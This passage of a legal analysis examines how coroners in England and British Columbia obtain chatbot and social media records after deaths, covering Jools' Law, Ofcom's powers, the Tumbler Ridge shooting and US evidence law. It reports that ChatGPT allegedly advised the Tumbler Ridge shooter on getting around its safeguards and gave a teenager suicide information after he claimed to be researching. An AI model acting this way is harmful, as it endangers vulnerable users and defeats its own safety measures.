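Roome wanted records to be preserved without anyone having to ask. On 13 February 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, phoned to tell her that the government would introduce this, according to the local news report *No platform gets a free pass* (SoGlos, 2026). When the House of Lords debated the change on 11 March, the government and the peer who had proposed a rival amendment both wanted notices to go out automatically. Weeks of talks had not quite settled the wording, to the peer's disappointment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

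The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. Section 247, known as Jools' Law, requires a senior coroner to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning that the body of a child aged 5 to 17 is in the area. The coroner need not do so if the death does not require an investigation, or if the coroner is satisfied that information about the child's internet use is not relevant to the death. Ofcom would then issue its notices in response to the coroner's notification.

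The Act also shortens the first retention period in England and Wales from a year to six months. That seems reasonable, because automatic notices will cover many children whose records no one will ever need. But the average inquest lasts longer than six months, so a coroner who has not yet obtained the records will often have to apply for an extension.

The duty to notify Ofcom was not in force when barristers at Doughty Street Chambers wrote about it in late July 2026. Only a minor provision of section 247, on how ministers may draft regulations, had taken effect by then, on 29 June. The regulations can specify which services must receive preservation notices without a coroner having to name them, but no such regulations existed when Durran wrote her guidance. In early December 2026 her guidance still had its September 2025 text and did not mention the new duty. Preservation therefore very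 likely still depends on a coroner asking for it.

Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026) predicts that once companies routinely keep records, coroners will find it hard to justify not looking at them, because a coroner cannot know beforehand what the data will show. The barristers also ask whether coroners' courts have the technical means to examine so much material, and warn that adults can entirely misunderstand teenagers' messages.

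### How often coroners use these powers

Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a letter of 23 July, gives figures up to 29 May 2026. By then, coroners had made 119 requests to preserve records in the eight months since such requests became possible, and 13 requests for the records themselves in 26 months. The letter lists no reports under section 163 of the Online Safety Act, which separately allows Ofcom to write an expert report for a coroner.

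| | Preservation requests | Requests for records |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (records from April) | not available | 4 |
| 2025 (preservation from 30 September) | 26 | 2 |
| 2026 (to 29 May) | 93 | 7 |

The number of children is probably much smaller than the number of requests, because Ofcom appears to count each service separately. All four requests for records in 2024 came from Greater Lincolnshire, and an earlier letter, Ofcom's *Section 101 powers*, states that the first four concerned a single investigation. The preservation requests came from only 18 of the more than 70 coroner areas in England and Wales. Ofcom did not explain why there were 44 in March 2026 and none in April or May.

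Ofcom counted a response to all of these requests. For a preservation request, a response means the company complied, but a company that searched and found no account has presumably complied too. So the 100% response rate does not show how many children's records survived.

### Leo Barber and Google

Ofcom defines a response to a records request as a company providing at least part of the information. This is hard to reconcile with the case of Leo Barber, a 16-year-old whose parents gave police what they believed were his usernames and passwords.

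Leo had used a Gmail address to join the suicide website and an Android phone to read it. The coroner, Edmund Gritt, sent Ofcom a Schedule 5 notice asking it to use section 101 to obtain evidence from Google about Leo's online activity. Gritt reported on 9 October 2025 that Google had provided nothing under this procedure. He understood Google's position to be that the data was part of the records of Google LLC, an American company outside the jurisdiction of England and Wales, and that US law prohibited it from complying.

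Ofcom's figures include only one request from South London, Gritt's area, and it dates from 2025. If that was his request, Ofcom recorded at least a partial answer, but the coroner recorded none. Ofcom may have received something of no use to him, or it may have counted a letter explaining Google's refusal, although its definition should exclude such a letter. The published figures do not name the companies, so they cannot resolve the discrepancy.

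Gritt took no position on whether Google was right about US law. He was worried that in another inquest the parents might not know the passwords. A prevention of future deaths report has to identify a risk to life, and an obstacle to gathering evidence is not obviously one. Gritt argued that inquests collectively reduce the risk of further deaths, so anything that obstructs them increases it. The argument is indirect but sound, as long as someone acts on what inquests find.

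The passwords did not give him a full record either. Leo's posts showed that he had read other material on the site, but there was no evidence of what it was.

The Act can apply to a foreign company whose service has enough of a connection with the UK, and Ofcom's notices can require documents held abroad. The Act therefore reaches further than Gritt suggested in describing the gap as one between providers inside the jurisdiction, which section 101 covers, and providers outside it. Google disputed whether it could lawfully obey. Durran recognises the same problem in her guidance, suggesting that coroners ask Ofcom about "barriers imposed by foreign law" before they frame a request.

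Gritt addressed his report only to Google's UK arm, which could not change American law, and sent Ofcom a copy for information. No government department had to reply. In its formal response, Google said it was "deeply saddened" by the circumstances of Leo's death and understood its responsibility to keep users safe "while still ensuring the free flow of information". It addressed section 101 separately. Gritt had finished Leo's inquest without any records from the company.

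### Which AI chatbots are covered

Ofcom can use section 101 only against the provider of a regulated service, a business that supports such a service or controls access to it, or a company that used to be one of these. The main kinds of regulated service are user-to-user services and search services. The *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as an internet service on which content that one user generates, uploads or shares "may be encountered by another user". A social network clearly meets this definition, but a chatbot that only exchanges messages with one person at a time seems not to, because the company's software is not another user.

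Many chatbots do more than that. An app where people create characters for others to talk to is probably a user-to-user service. A chatbot that searches across the web may be a search service. A chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok on X, is part of a service that is already regulated. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still reporting on an investigation into Grok on X.

ChatGPT can search the web, and users can share their conversations, so Ofcom would have a good argument that it is regulated. OpenAI could reply that only those functions are regulated, and that a private conversation is not part of them. The wording of section 101 favours Ofcom, because it refers to a child's use of a regulated service, and a chat log contains both what the child wrote and what the child read. A court may interpret the section differently.

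The result is rather arbitrary. If two children had the same conversation with two different chatbots, a coroner might be able to get Ofcom's help in only one case, because that chatbot could also search the web. In the other case, the coroner would have to rely on a Schedule 5 notice to the company.

The 2026 legislation does not remove this difference. Section 247 changes when Ofcom must send preservation notices, but not which companies it can send them to. *Part 3 Online safety etc* of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets ministers make companies restrict children's access to specified "internet services", a broader term than "regulated services" that could include any chatbot. This power gives coroners no right to records of what a child did on a service. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* notes that ministers have up to 12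 months after publishing a progress statement to put the first regulations before Parliament, and can take six months more if they explain the delay.

Ministers also said in February 2026 that they intended to make every AI chatbot follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. That would help coroners only if it also brought the chatbots within section 101. A chatbot can harm a vulnerable child without producing anything illegal, so whether it must follow those rules and whether section 101 covers it need to be settled separately.

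So far there is little sign that coroners have used Ofcom to investigate chatbots. The inquest into the death of Luca Cella Walker, who had asked ChatGPT about suicide, took place in Hampshire, which does not appear in Ofcom's list of requests. The court must have learned about the conversation in some other way, perhaps from one of his devices. If he had deleted the conversation, or used a device that nobody could unlock, the coroner might not have known to ask for it.

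### When an adult dies

In section 101, a child is someone under 18. If the person who died was 18 or over, the coroner gets almost none of the newer help.

| Power | Death of a child | Death of an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Coroner's own notice to a company | Yes | Yes |
| Ofcom obtains records from a company | Yes | No |
| Ofcom orders preservation at a coroner's request | Yes | No |
| Automatic preservation | Ages 5 to 17, once in force | No |
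| Ofcom writes an expert report | Yes | Yes, but it cannot use section 101 to gather evidence for it |

Privacy is one reason to treat adults differently. An adult may have told a chatbot things they deliberately kept from their family, and inquests are public. But the coroner would decide what to disclose, as already happens with medical records and private letters, and could redact anything irrelevant. Privacy is an even weaker objection to only preserving the records, since that doesn't let anyone read them.

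The gap matters more for chatbots than it did for the platforms Molly Russell used, because many of the people who confide in chatbots are adults. A coroner who learns that an adult had been talking to a chatbot can write to the provider and ask it to keep the chat log, but can't back the request with a preservation notice. If the provider routinely deletes the log before acting on the letter, or the user had already erased it, the inquest may have to depend on whatever is left on the person's phone.

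## Records held in another country

In Leo Barber's case, Google relied on US law to withhold its records. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose chatbots are among the most widely used, are all American, so coroners elsewhere are likely to meet the same objection. The main test so far of how to overcome it is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province, its privacy commissioner and the victims' families have all tried to get records of the attacker's use of ChatGPT, and an inquest is supposed to follow.

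### The attack and the two accounts

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. The attack injured another 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

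OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its staff reviewed conversations it had flagged as worrying. The company considered alerting the Canadian authorities at the time, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). It decided not to because her activity did not meet its internal threshold of an "imminent" threat, as Boynton (2026) reported in *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. She got round the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI contacted the RCMP, the federal force that polices most of British Columbia, only after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account.

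Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The province alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders overruled them, but no court has tested the claim. ChatGPT's side of the conversations was not public until the autumn, when the American magazine Mother Jones published two articles about them. The second relied on several unnamed sources. It reported that the chatbot had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards.

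An investigator would therefore want two kinds of evidence from OpenAI. The chat logs would show what ChatGPT wrote to her. Internal messages and staff testimony would show why nobody called the police. American law treats the two kinds very differently.

### The inquest

Jatinder Baidwan, British Columbia's chief coroner, ordered an inquest on 3 March, to be held with a jury of five to seven people, according to the BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He did not have to order one, because an inquest in the province is normally compulsory only when someone dies in the care or control of the police. Of the 14 inquests that the BC Coroners Service lists for 2024, 12 involved the police. For other deaths, the chief coroner may order an inquest to address public concern, bring out information or help prevent further deaths.

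Depner (2026), in *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*, reported that the inquest would look at how people in crisis get help, how mental health services work with the police, how the attacker obtained guns, and how online platforms and AI companies share information with the police. The last subject covers OpenAI's decision in June 2025. Baidwan did not list the effect of ChatGPT's replies on Van Rootselaar as a subject, but he told the local paper that the terms of reference were "as wide as we want them to be" and that he could go back years if something was relevant to the deaths (Tumbler RidgeLines' *Chief coroner declares inquest, though details are still scarce*).

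Baidwan said he had no power to compel OpenAI to take part because it is an American company. He expected most businesses to cooperate because it was in their interest. This was reasonable at the time, because OpenAI had approached the RCMP itself. The company has since refused to give the province the chat history and has gone to court to resist the privacy commissioner. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits, so it has good reason not to volunteer evidence to a public hearing. Baidwan has said that anything in the inquest will be open to the public. When a reporter asked whether that would include the ChatGPT transcripts, he would not promise it, according to the Western Standard.

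Claire Rattee, a Conservative member of the provincial legislature, welcomed the inquest but still wanted a public inquiry. Bob Zimmer, the federal MP for the area, said that the families needed answers about the shooter's mental health, her access to guns and the role of AI (Global News' *Inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting will go ahead, B.C. chief coroner says*). The public safety minister, Nina Krieger, did not rule out an inquiry into any unanswered questions, but warned against putting families through two processes at once. Baidwan doubted that an inquiry would find anything the inquest missed, though he said the decision belonged to the premier's office.

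By early December 2026 the BC Coroners Service had not announced a date for the inquest. Baidwan had said it would not join the backlog and would start as soon as all the information was available. His office usually waits for the police to finish, although he thought this "may not be that important" here. Krieger said in May that the police investigation was in its final stages (The Canadian Press (2026), *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options*). In July the RCMP still described it as "active and ongoing" (Hitchins (2026), *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*).

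Other inquests in the province have taken much longer to begin. The RCMP shot and killed Jared Lowndes on Vancouver Island in July 2021 (Coyne, 2026, *B.C. coroner calls inquest into RCMP shooting death on Vancouver Island*). His inquest is scheduled to start on 7 December 2026, nearly five and a half years later (BC Gov News, 2026, *Coroner's inquest scheduled into death of Jared Lowndes*). OpenAI's records about Van Rootselaar should still exist after a long wait, because parties to an American lawsuit must keep relevant evidence.

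### The privacy commissioner's order

British Columbia's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner, an independent regulator, has already done what Baidwan said he could not do. It asked OpenAI for its policies and practices and for details of Van Rootselaar's interactions with its products, but the company did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the information in September, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OpenAI then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order, the office announced on 27 October (OIPC's *Newsroom*).

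The commissioner wants to know how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies, including details from online content or other users' conversations, and whether this is appropriate given that the replies might influence how people behave. These questions bear more directly on how ChatGPT affected Van Rootselaar than anything Baidwan listed.

OpenAI did not immediately comment on its challenge, but in an earlier privacy case it argued that Canadian law did not apply to it because it had had no physical presence in Canada at the relevant time. *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (Scassa, 2026) describes the case, which four Canadian commissioners investigated for almost three years. They decided that OpenAI had a "real and substantial connection" to Canada anyway, because it offered free and paid services there, applied its terms of service to Canadian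 users and collected their personal information. Canadian courts had accepted similar reasoning in cases about Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. If OpenAI relies on its location again, it will probably lose on that point.

The same reasoning might support a summons from a coroner, since Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT in British Columbia. Baidwan gave no sign that he intended to test that argument. If the commissioner won, the records would go to the privacy investigation, and the coroner would have to ask for them separately.

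### The lawsuits and the sealed chat logs

The first family to sue OpenAI did so in British Columbia's Supreme Court, where the mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was still in hospital, filed a claim in March (CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* (2026)). At the end of April, other families sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In September, 30 more people announced lawsuits. The premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

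The province itself sued in the federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. Niki Sharma, the attorney general, said the government had asked OpenAI for the chat history and the company had refused. "We should all be asking them why," she said (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

A week earlier OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. It said that many witnesses and records were there and that a court in the province could compel evidence more easily. That is a fair point about the school, the local police and the mental health services, but it does not help anyone who wants OpenAI's own records, because the chief coroner says he cannot compel the company and the company is fighting the privacy commissioner's order. Sharma answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States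 not to report Van Rootselaar.

On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled on whether the public could see the chat logs. The logs were already before the court, so this was not an order to give them to the plaintiffs, though some headlines suggested it was. OpenAI and Altman wanted to keep them sealed, or hidden from the public. American courts normally keep their files open, and a party who wants to seal records like these must give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's interest in seeing them. Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not done so. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported much of what the logs contained (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)).

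OpenAI made three more arguments. It pointed to the continuing RCMP investigation, but Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. She dismissed OpenAI's citation of British Columbia's privacy law as a "vague reference". After more than a month, no person or organisation in the province had claimed a privacy interest. OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that stops companies from revealing the contents of their users' electronic communications, but Corley found it had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT.

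Corley allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested. Conversations that include "tactical advice and operational guidance" about making weapons or explosives will not be released with the rest, and the parties have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for keeping them sealed. Some identifying information will also stay hidden, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including when that person allegedly asked for violent sexual fantasies.

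Corley set the release for 8 December. When Faisal reported on the ruling on 7 December, the logs were not yet public.

Releasing the logs would solve part of Baidwan's problem. The strict rules of evidence do not apply at an inquest in British Columbia, so a jury could read the logs from the court's file without OpenAI's help. However, the logs cannot show why OpenAI decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs may get OpenAI's internal records through discovery, but these will become public only if someone files them in court and a judge leaves them unsealed. If OpenAI settles the cases first, the inquest may never obtain the records.

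### Asking an American court for evidence

Baidwan's summons has no force in California, but an American judge could order OpenAI to provide evidence for him. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, a federal court can order a person or company in its district to testify or produce documents "for use in a proceeding in a foreign or international tribunal". The tribunal can apply, as can anyone with an interest in its proceedings, including a bereaved family. The judge can refuse, and will consider how burdensome the request is and whether the applicant is trying to evade the foreign country's limits on gathering evidence. An application about OpenAI could go to the San Francisco court that is already hearing the lawsuits.

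It is unclear whether an inquest counts as a tribunal under section 1782. The closest precedent involves an English inquest. Sahar Daftary died in a fall from a twelfth-floor flat in Manchester in December 2008. Her family doubted that she had taken her own life and wanted three weeks of records from her Facebook account for the inquest. In July 2012 Paul Grewal, a magistrate judge in California, let them serve a subpoena on Facebook under section 1782. He did so before hearing from Facebook, so nobody had yet argued that an inquest was not a tribunal. Two months later he cancelled the subpoena for a different reason (Grewal, 2012, *In re Request for Order Requiring Facebook, Inc*).

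In a 2022 case about private arbitration, the US Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "tribunal" to bodies that exercise governmental authority and decide disputes. A coroner clearly exercises governmental authority. It is less clear that a coroner decides disputes, because an inquest makes formal findings but cannot settle anyone's liability. It is hard to predict whether a judge would side with a family's lawyer, who would stress the findings, or a company's lawyer, who would stress the lack of liability.

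A public inquiry would have a harder time than an inquest. In 1973 a Manitoba court asked for help questioning witnesses in California for a provincial commission of inquiry. The federal appeals court that covers California refused, because the commission's investigation was unconnected to any judicial dispute and so the commission was not a tribunal. The Supreme Court has since read section 1782 more generously in some respects, but a public inquiry would still have to overcome the 1973 decision. Those who want a public inquiry into Tumbler Ridge expect it to uncover more than an inquest would. That may be true of the police, the schools and the health service, but an inquest might be slightly better placed to get OpenAI's records.

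The Manitoba request was a letter of request, in which a court in one country formally asks a court in another to collect evidence. This traditional method is usually slow. The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 standardises these letters for "civil or commercial matters" and requires them to come from a judicial authority for use in judicial proceedings. Britain and the United States have joined the Convention, but Canada has not.

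A coroner in England is a judicial officer and an inquest is not a criminal case, so the convention arguably applies. But a coroner's Schedule 5 powers include no procedure for sending a letter of request, so the coroner would probably need the High Court's help. The argument is weaker for a British inquiry panel, which is not a court even when a judge chairs it. American judges also use section 1782 to carry out letters from abroad, so sending one does not avoid the question of what counts as a tribunal. A coroner may as well apply to the American court directly.

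### The Stored Communications Act

Grewal cancelled the Daftary family's subpoena because of the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect email and other messages that companies hold for people. A company that carries or stores messages for the public may reveal their contents only in listed circumstances, such as when the sender or recipient consents or American investigators have a warrant. The list does not include civil subpoenas. Google may well have had this law in mind when it refused to provide Leo Barber's records.

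The same law has limited what other foreign applicants could obtain. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington sided with Facebook against The Gambia, which wanted deleted private messages for its genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice (Sidley, an American law firm). In 2023 a federal judge in California granted only part of a request to Discord, a chat service, from two companies involved in a Canadian lawsuit, and declined to make Discord produce passwords or the content of certain accounts (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *In Re Ex Parte Application of Path Network, Inc*).

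Consent is a partial solution, because it allows a company to release records but does not force it to. Facebook had asked Grewal to decide, if he upheld the subpoena, whether Daftary's family could consent on her behalf. He cancelled the subpoena and so did not decide this, but he noted that Facebook was free to accept the family's consent and release the records voluntarily. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the representatives of a dead man's estate could consent to the release of his emails.

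The law restricts other kinds of record much less. A company may tell a foreign coroner when an account was opened and when someone logged in, because these are not the contents of messages. The company's internal deliberations have no special protection either. If an American judge accepted that the Tumbler Ridge inquest was a tribunal, the Stored Communications Act should not stop the judge from ordering OpenAI to produce most of its internal emails about Van Rootselaar, or its staff to testify about them, though passages that quoted her conversations might need redacting. A coroner who mainly wants to know why nobody called the RCMP therefore has a better chance of getting the relevant evidence than the Daftary family had.

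Chat logs may also fall outside the law altogether. An email company only carries a message to another person, whereas OpenAI's own software receives a ChatGPT user's prompt and replies to it. On that view OpenAI is the recipient and may disclose the message, as the recipient of a letter may. OpenAI could argue that it stores and processes conversations on its users' behalf, which the law also protects. But that protection applies only when the company has no permission to look at the material for other purposes, and OpenAI does look at it, as it did when its staff reviewed Van Rootselaar's conversations.

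Corley's ruling gives limited support to the view that the law does not protect chat logs. OpenAI had to justify secrecy in that dispute, and she decided that it had failed to show that the law covered ChatGPT. She did not decide whether a foreign coroner could force the company to hand over logs. Another judge in California would not have to follow her, and OpenAI may argue the point better next time. Still, her decision is the best precedent that a coroner or a bereaved family could cite.

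A chatbot conversation has no second user, which makes it harder for a British coroner to get the log under section 101 but easier to argue that the American law does not protect it.

### Treaties on criminal evidence

The police have a more reliable way to get chat logs. The United States has a treaty with Canada, and a similar one with Britain, under which the two governments collect evidence for each other's criminal investigations. The police send a request through their own government to the US Department of Justice. To get the contents of someone's messages, American prosecutors must then persuade a judge that the records probably contain evidence of a crime. If the judge issues a warrant, the Stored Communications Act no longer prevents disclosure. Since 2022, a separate agreement with the United States has also let British investigators send orders for evidence of serious crimes directly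 to American companies.

Neither an inquest nor a public inquiry can use these arrangements directly, because neither investigates a crime in order to prosecute someone. Both can benefit indirectly from police investigations. "We always use the findings of a police investigation in our coroner's inquest," Baidwan told the local paper. The RCMP said in February that it was reviewing the contents of electronic devices and online activity, so it may already hold some of Van Rootselaar's conversations. If the police obtained any under the treaty, the coroner may need American permission to use them in public, because such treaties usually restrict the use of evidence to the purpose of the original request.

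This route requires a suspected crime. The killings at Tumbler Ridge were crimes, even though the killer is dead and cannot stand trial. After a suicide, the police often have no offence to investigate. The same obstacle kept a detective from getting Jools Sweeney's TikTok data.

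## Deciding whether an AI system played a part

A coroner who obtains a chat log must still decide whether the conversation falls within the scope of the inquest and, after hearing the evidence, whether the conversation contributed to the death. The leading cases concern benefits, policing and medical care, so coroners have to adapt them to chatbots.

### How far a coroner may look

Jodey Whiting, a 42-year-old from Teesside, had a long history of mental illness and suicidal thoughts. In February 2017 the Department for Work and Pensions stopped her main benefit because she had missed a medical assessment, and she died two weeks later. At the inquest that May, her mother called the loss of the money the "last straw". The coroner said it was not her function to question the Department's decisions, and recorded the one-word conclusion "Suicide".

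Whiting's mother, Joy Dove, later obtained two reports. In one, an independent examiner found that the Department had missed five opportunities to consider Whiting's mental health. In the other, a psychiatrist, Trevor Turner, thought the Department's failings had probably affected Whiting's state of mind just before she died. In 2021 the High Court refused to order a new inquest, partly because Turner had linked the failings to her state of mind but not to her death.

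The Court of Appeal disagreed in March 2023. In *Dove v HM Coroner*, Whipple (2023) rejected the distinction because Whiting's suicide was "the end point to which her mental health problems brought her". Even in an ordinary inquest, a coroner may look at what made someone's mental health worse. The coroner's barrister had warned that families would press coroners to investigate the causes of psychiatric illness, which is often difficult and controversial. Whipple replied that coroners already have to consider the state of mind of anyone who may have intended to die. She also saw no reason to treat psychiatric causes differently from physical ones, since the discretion to consider contributory factors "cannot depend on the form those factors take". On that reasoning, a coroner may examine a conversation with a chatbot just as they may examine a decision about benefits.

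Whipple left the scope to the coroner, but she thought the Department's individual errors fell outside an ordinary inquest. The new coroner could record that officials had wrongly stopped the benefit and that this had harmed Whiting, but probably would not examine why they had made the mistake. A coroner taking the same approach could examine what a chatbot wrote to someone without examining how the company had trained it.

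It is less clear how the ruling applies to private companies. UK Inquest Law Blog's *What does ‘by what means’ actually mean?* suggests that coroners would rarely investigate a partner's infidelity in public, but would find it harder to ignore a public body's shortcomings. An AI company is neither a partner nor a public body. But Whipple ordered a new inquest partly because the Department deals with very many vulnerable people, and so does the provider of a popular chatbot.

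The second inquest ended in June 2025, eight years after the first. *Fresh Inquest into the Death of Jodey Whiting Concludes* (Hartley, 2025) reports that the senior coroner, Clare Bailey, concluded that Whiting took her own life after the wrongful withdrawal of her benefits caused a significant deterioration in her mental state.

Dove had also argued, unsuccessfully, that the state had failed to protect her daughter's life, which would have required the wider inquiry under Article 2. The duty to protect a particular person usually arises only when the authorities know, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to that person's life and have taken responsibility for their safety, as they do for prisoners and detained patients. Neither was true of the Department. A hospital that gave a detained patient a chatbot to talk to would already be responsible for that patient's safety, and the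 inquest could ask why staff had relied on the chatbot. A public body that only offered a chatbot on its website would probably have no such duty to everyone who used it.

A more recent case limits what a coroner can leave out of an inquest. Linda O'Brien died in May 2020, apparently while trying to escape from a man whom a court had ordered to stay away from her. A month earlier, police officers had found him in her flat but did not arrest him, because their checks had not shown the court order. The coroner confined the inquest to the last two days of her life, reasoning that nobody could know whether an arrest in April would have kept the man away in May.

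In April 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed that decision. Edis (2026), in *Sharon O'Brien, R (on the application of) v HM Assistant Coroner*, noted that the coroner had not obtained the man's criminal record, which would have helped show whether a court would have kept him in custody. The coroner had also applied the wrong test, because he needed to consider only what would probably have happened. Kirby (2026), in *The Court of Appeal rejects the premature restriction of scope*, concludes from the case that coroners must not rely on incomplete evidence to decide what caused a death.

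Coroners still have wide discretion over the scope of an inquest. But a coroner who refuses, without reading a chat log, to consider it on the ground that it could not have made any difference now risks a successful challenge.

Jools Sweeney's case suggests that a family may need little evidence to raise the question of whether an AI system played a part. Warby and Williams thought that his very heavy use of TikTok in itself raised questions about its influence on him. They also noted the uncertainty about the content of videos that had since been removed. They left the new coroner to decide the inquest's scope.

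### The inquest into Luca Cella Walker's death

The inquest into Luca's death took place three weeks before the O'Brien ruling. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, heard about Luca's conversation with ChatGPT, so scope was not the main difficulty. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for ‘most successful’ way* (2026) reports that Detective Sergeant Garry Knight told the court Luca had used ChatGPT at about 12.30 am, hours before he died. Knight said that ChatGPT was designed to suggest organisations such as the Samaritans, but that Luca had "sidestepped that" by saying he was asking for research purposes, and ChatGPT then gave him the information he wanted.

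Wilkinson said that ChatGPT seemed to apply "an element of worry" to such questions, but that this "certainly doesn't stop the conversation". The newspaper reported that he was concerned about the effect of AI but felt unable to act because of AI's growing scope. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, an automated summary of press coverage, gives a slightly different reason, that he was unable to mandate changes.

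The conclusion was suicide. The court had also heard that a "bully or be bullied" culture at Luca's former school was a "formative" factor in his difficulties, and that the death of another pupil had affected him. He had left 14 farewell messages. His parents had not known he was struggling.

Neither account mentions a prevention of future deaths report or any evidence from OpenAI, which said outside the inquest that it was working to make ChatGPT better at recognising distress. Neither reports a finding that ChatGPT contributed to the death. However, OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, states in text written by an AI system that ChatGPT's failure "directly contributed to his death".

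Wilkinson might have had trouble finding that ChatGPT contributed to Luca's death even if he had tried. Luca may have made up his mind before he opened ChatGPT, and the court seems to have had no psychiatric evidence about how the replies affected him. Wilkinson could have asked OpenAI why a claim to be doing research was enough to get past its safeguards, and backed the request with a Schedule 5 notice, though enforcing the notice in California would have been harder.

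He could have sent a prevention of future deaths report. No coroner can force a company to change its product, so lacking that power is no reason not to report. The duty to report depends on the risk of further deaths, and the coroner does not have to show that the same danger caused the death being investigated. Gritt wrote to Google partly about its failure to hand over records, which had played no part in Leo Barber's death. Coroners have also written to ministers about matters that no single company controls. After 15-year-old Frankie Thomas died, the assistant coroner for Surrey wrote to the Department for Education about online safety in schools, according to Leigh Day's *Coroner demands action from Department for Education to improve e-safety in schools* (2021). Bridgman (2025), in *Oliver Gorman*, wrote to several departments, including the one responsible for technology.

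The press reports do not give Wilkinson's full reasons. He may have thought the subject was too large for one letter, or that OpenAI was already doing what he would have asked. But a letter to the technology secretary would at least have required a reply.

### What counts as a contribution

The standard test comes from Leveson and Kerr (2016), in *Tainton v Preston and West Lancashire Coroner*. Something counts as contributing to a death if, on the balance of probabilities, it did so "more than minimally, negligibly or trivially". The contribution may be quite small, but the coroner must think it more likely than not that it was real. A coroner can therefore record a contribution when 60 per cent sure that a chatbot made a modest difference, but not when 40 per cent sure that it was the main cause.

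That ruling concerned James O'Neill, a prisoner who died of cancer in 2013. The health trust admitted that its staff should have referred him months earlier, but his specialist could not say when the cancer had spread and agreed that the benefit of an earlier diagnosis was only a possibility. The coroner did not let the jury consider whether the delay had shortened O'Neill's life, and the court upheld that decision because losing a better chance of survival was not enough. Similarly, evidence that chatbots make suicide somewhat more likely in general would not show that one of them contributed to a particular death.

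Statistics can still form part of the evidence. Hill Dickinson's *Medical causation* describes a later High Court case, about a delay in sending an ambulance, in which the court accepted that general figures could help but thought they were unlikely to be enough alone. For example, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, the great majority of whom survive. The conversations may have made some of them safer and others less safe, and a coroner cannot tell from the total which group one person belonged to.

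The ambulance case confirmed that coroners may let a jury consider a cause that is only possible, according to the barrister Christopher Adams (2019). They do not have to, according to an earlier ruling described in Mental Health Law Online's *R (Lewis) v HM Coroner for the Mid and North Division*.

In Whiting's case, Whipple said the High Court had been wrong to ask whether she would have died "but for" the Department's actions. This matters for chatbots because a provider can nearly always argue that a distressed person might have died anyway. Even if that is true, a conversation with the chatbot may have contributed to the death.

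The argument is harder to avoid when the complaint is about a failure to act. Edis said the question for a jury in O'Brien's case would be whether an arrest would probably have prevented her death. Similarly, a coroner asked whether a provider should have ended a conversation or alerted someone has to work out what would have happened if it had. Luca, for example, might have looked for the same information elsewhere.

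If an English coroner had to decide whether OpenAI's failure to report Jesse Van Rootselaar contributed to the deaths at Tumbler Ridge, the coroner would have to consider what the police would probably have done with a report in June 2025. Edis did not regard that kind of reasoning as speculation. He assumed that police, prosecutors and courts would have acted rationally on the evidence before them, and he accepted that experts could help where a coroner lacked the knowledge. However, O'Brien died only a month after the missed arrest, while the shooting happened about eight months after OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account, which left much more time for other events to affect the outcome. The inquest in British Columbia does not have to follow English rulings.

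Sometimes a coroner cannot determine whether an AI system contributed to a death. Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death* summarises the inquest into the death of Charlotte Leader, 23, whose last recorded messages, in July 2024, asked ChatGPT for help. The pathologist could not establish why she had died, so nobody could say whether ChatGPT's replies had played any part, and the inquest reached an open conclusion.

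### Why a conversation is harder to judge than a feed

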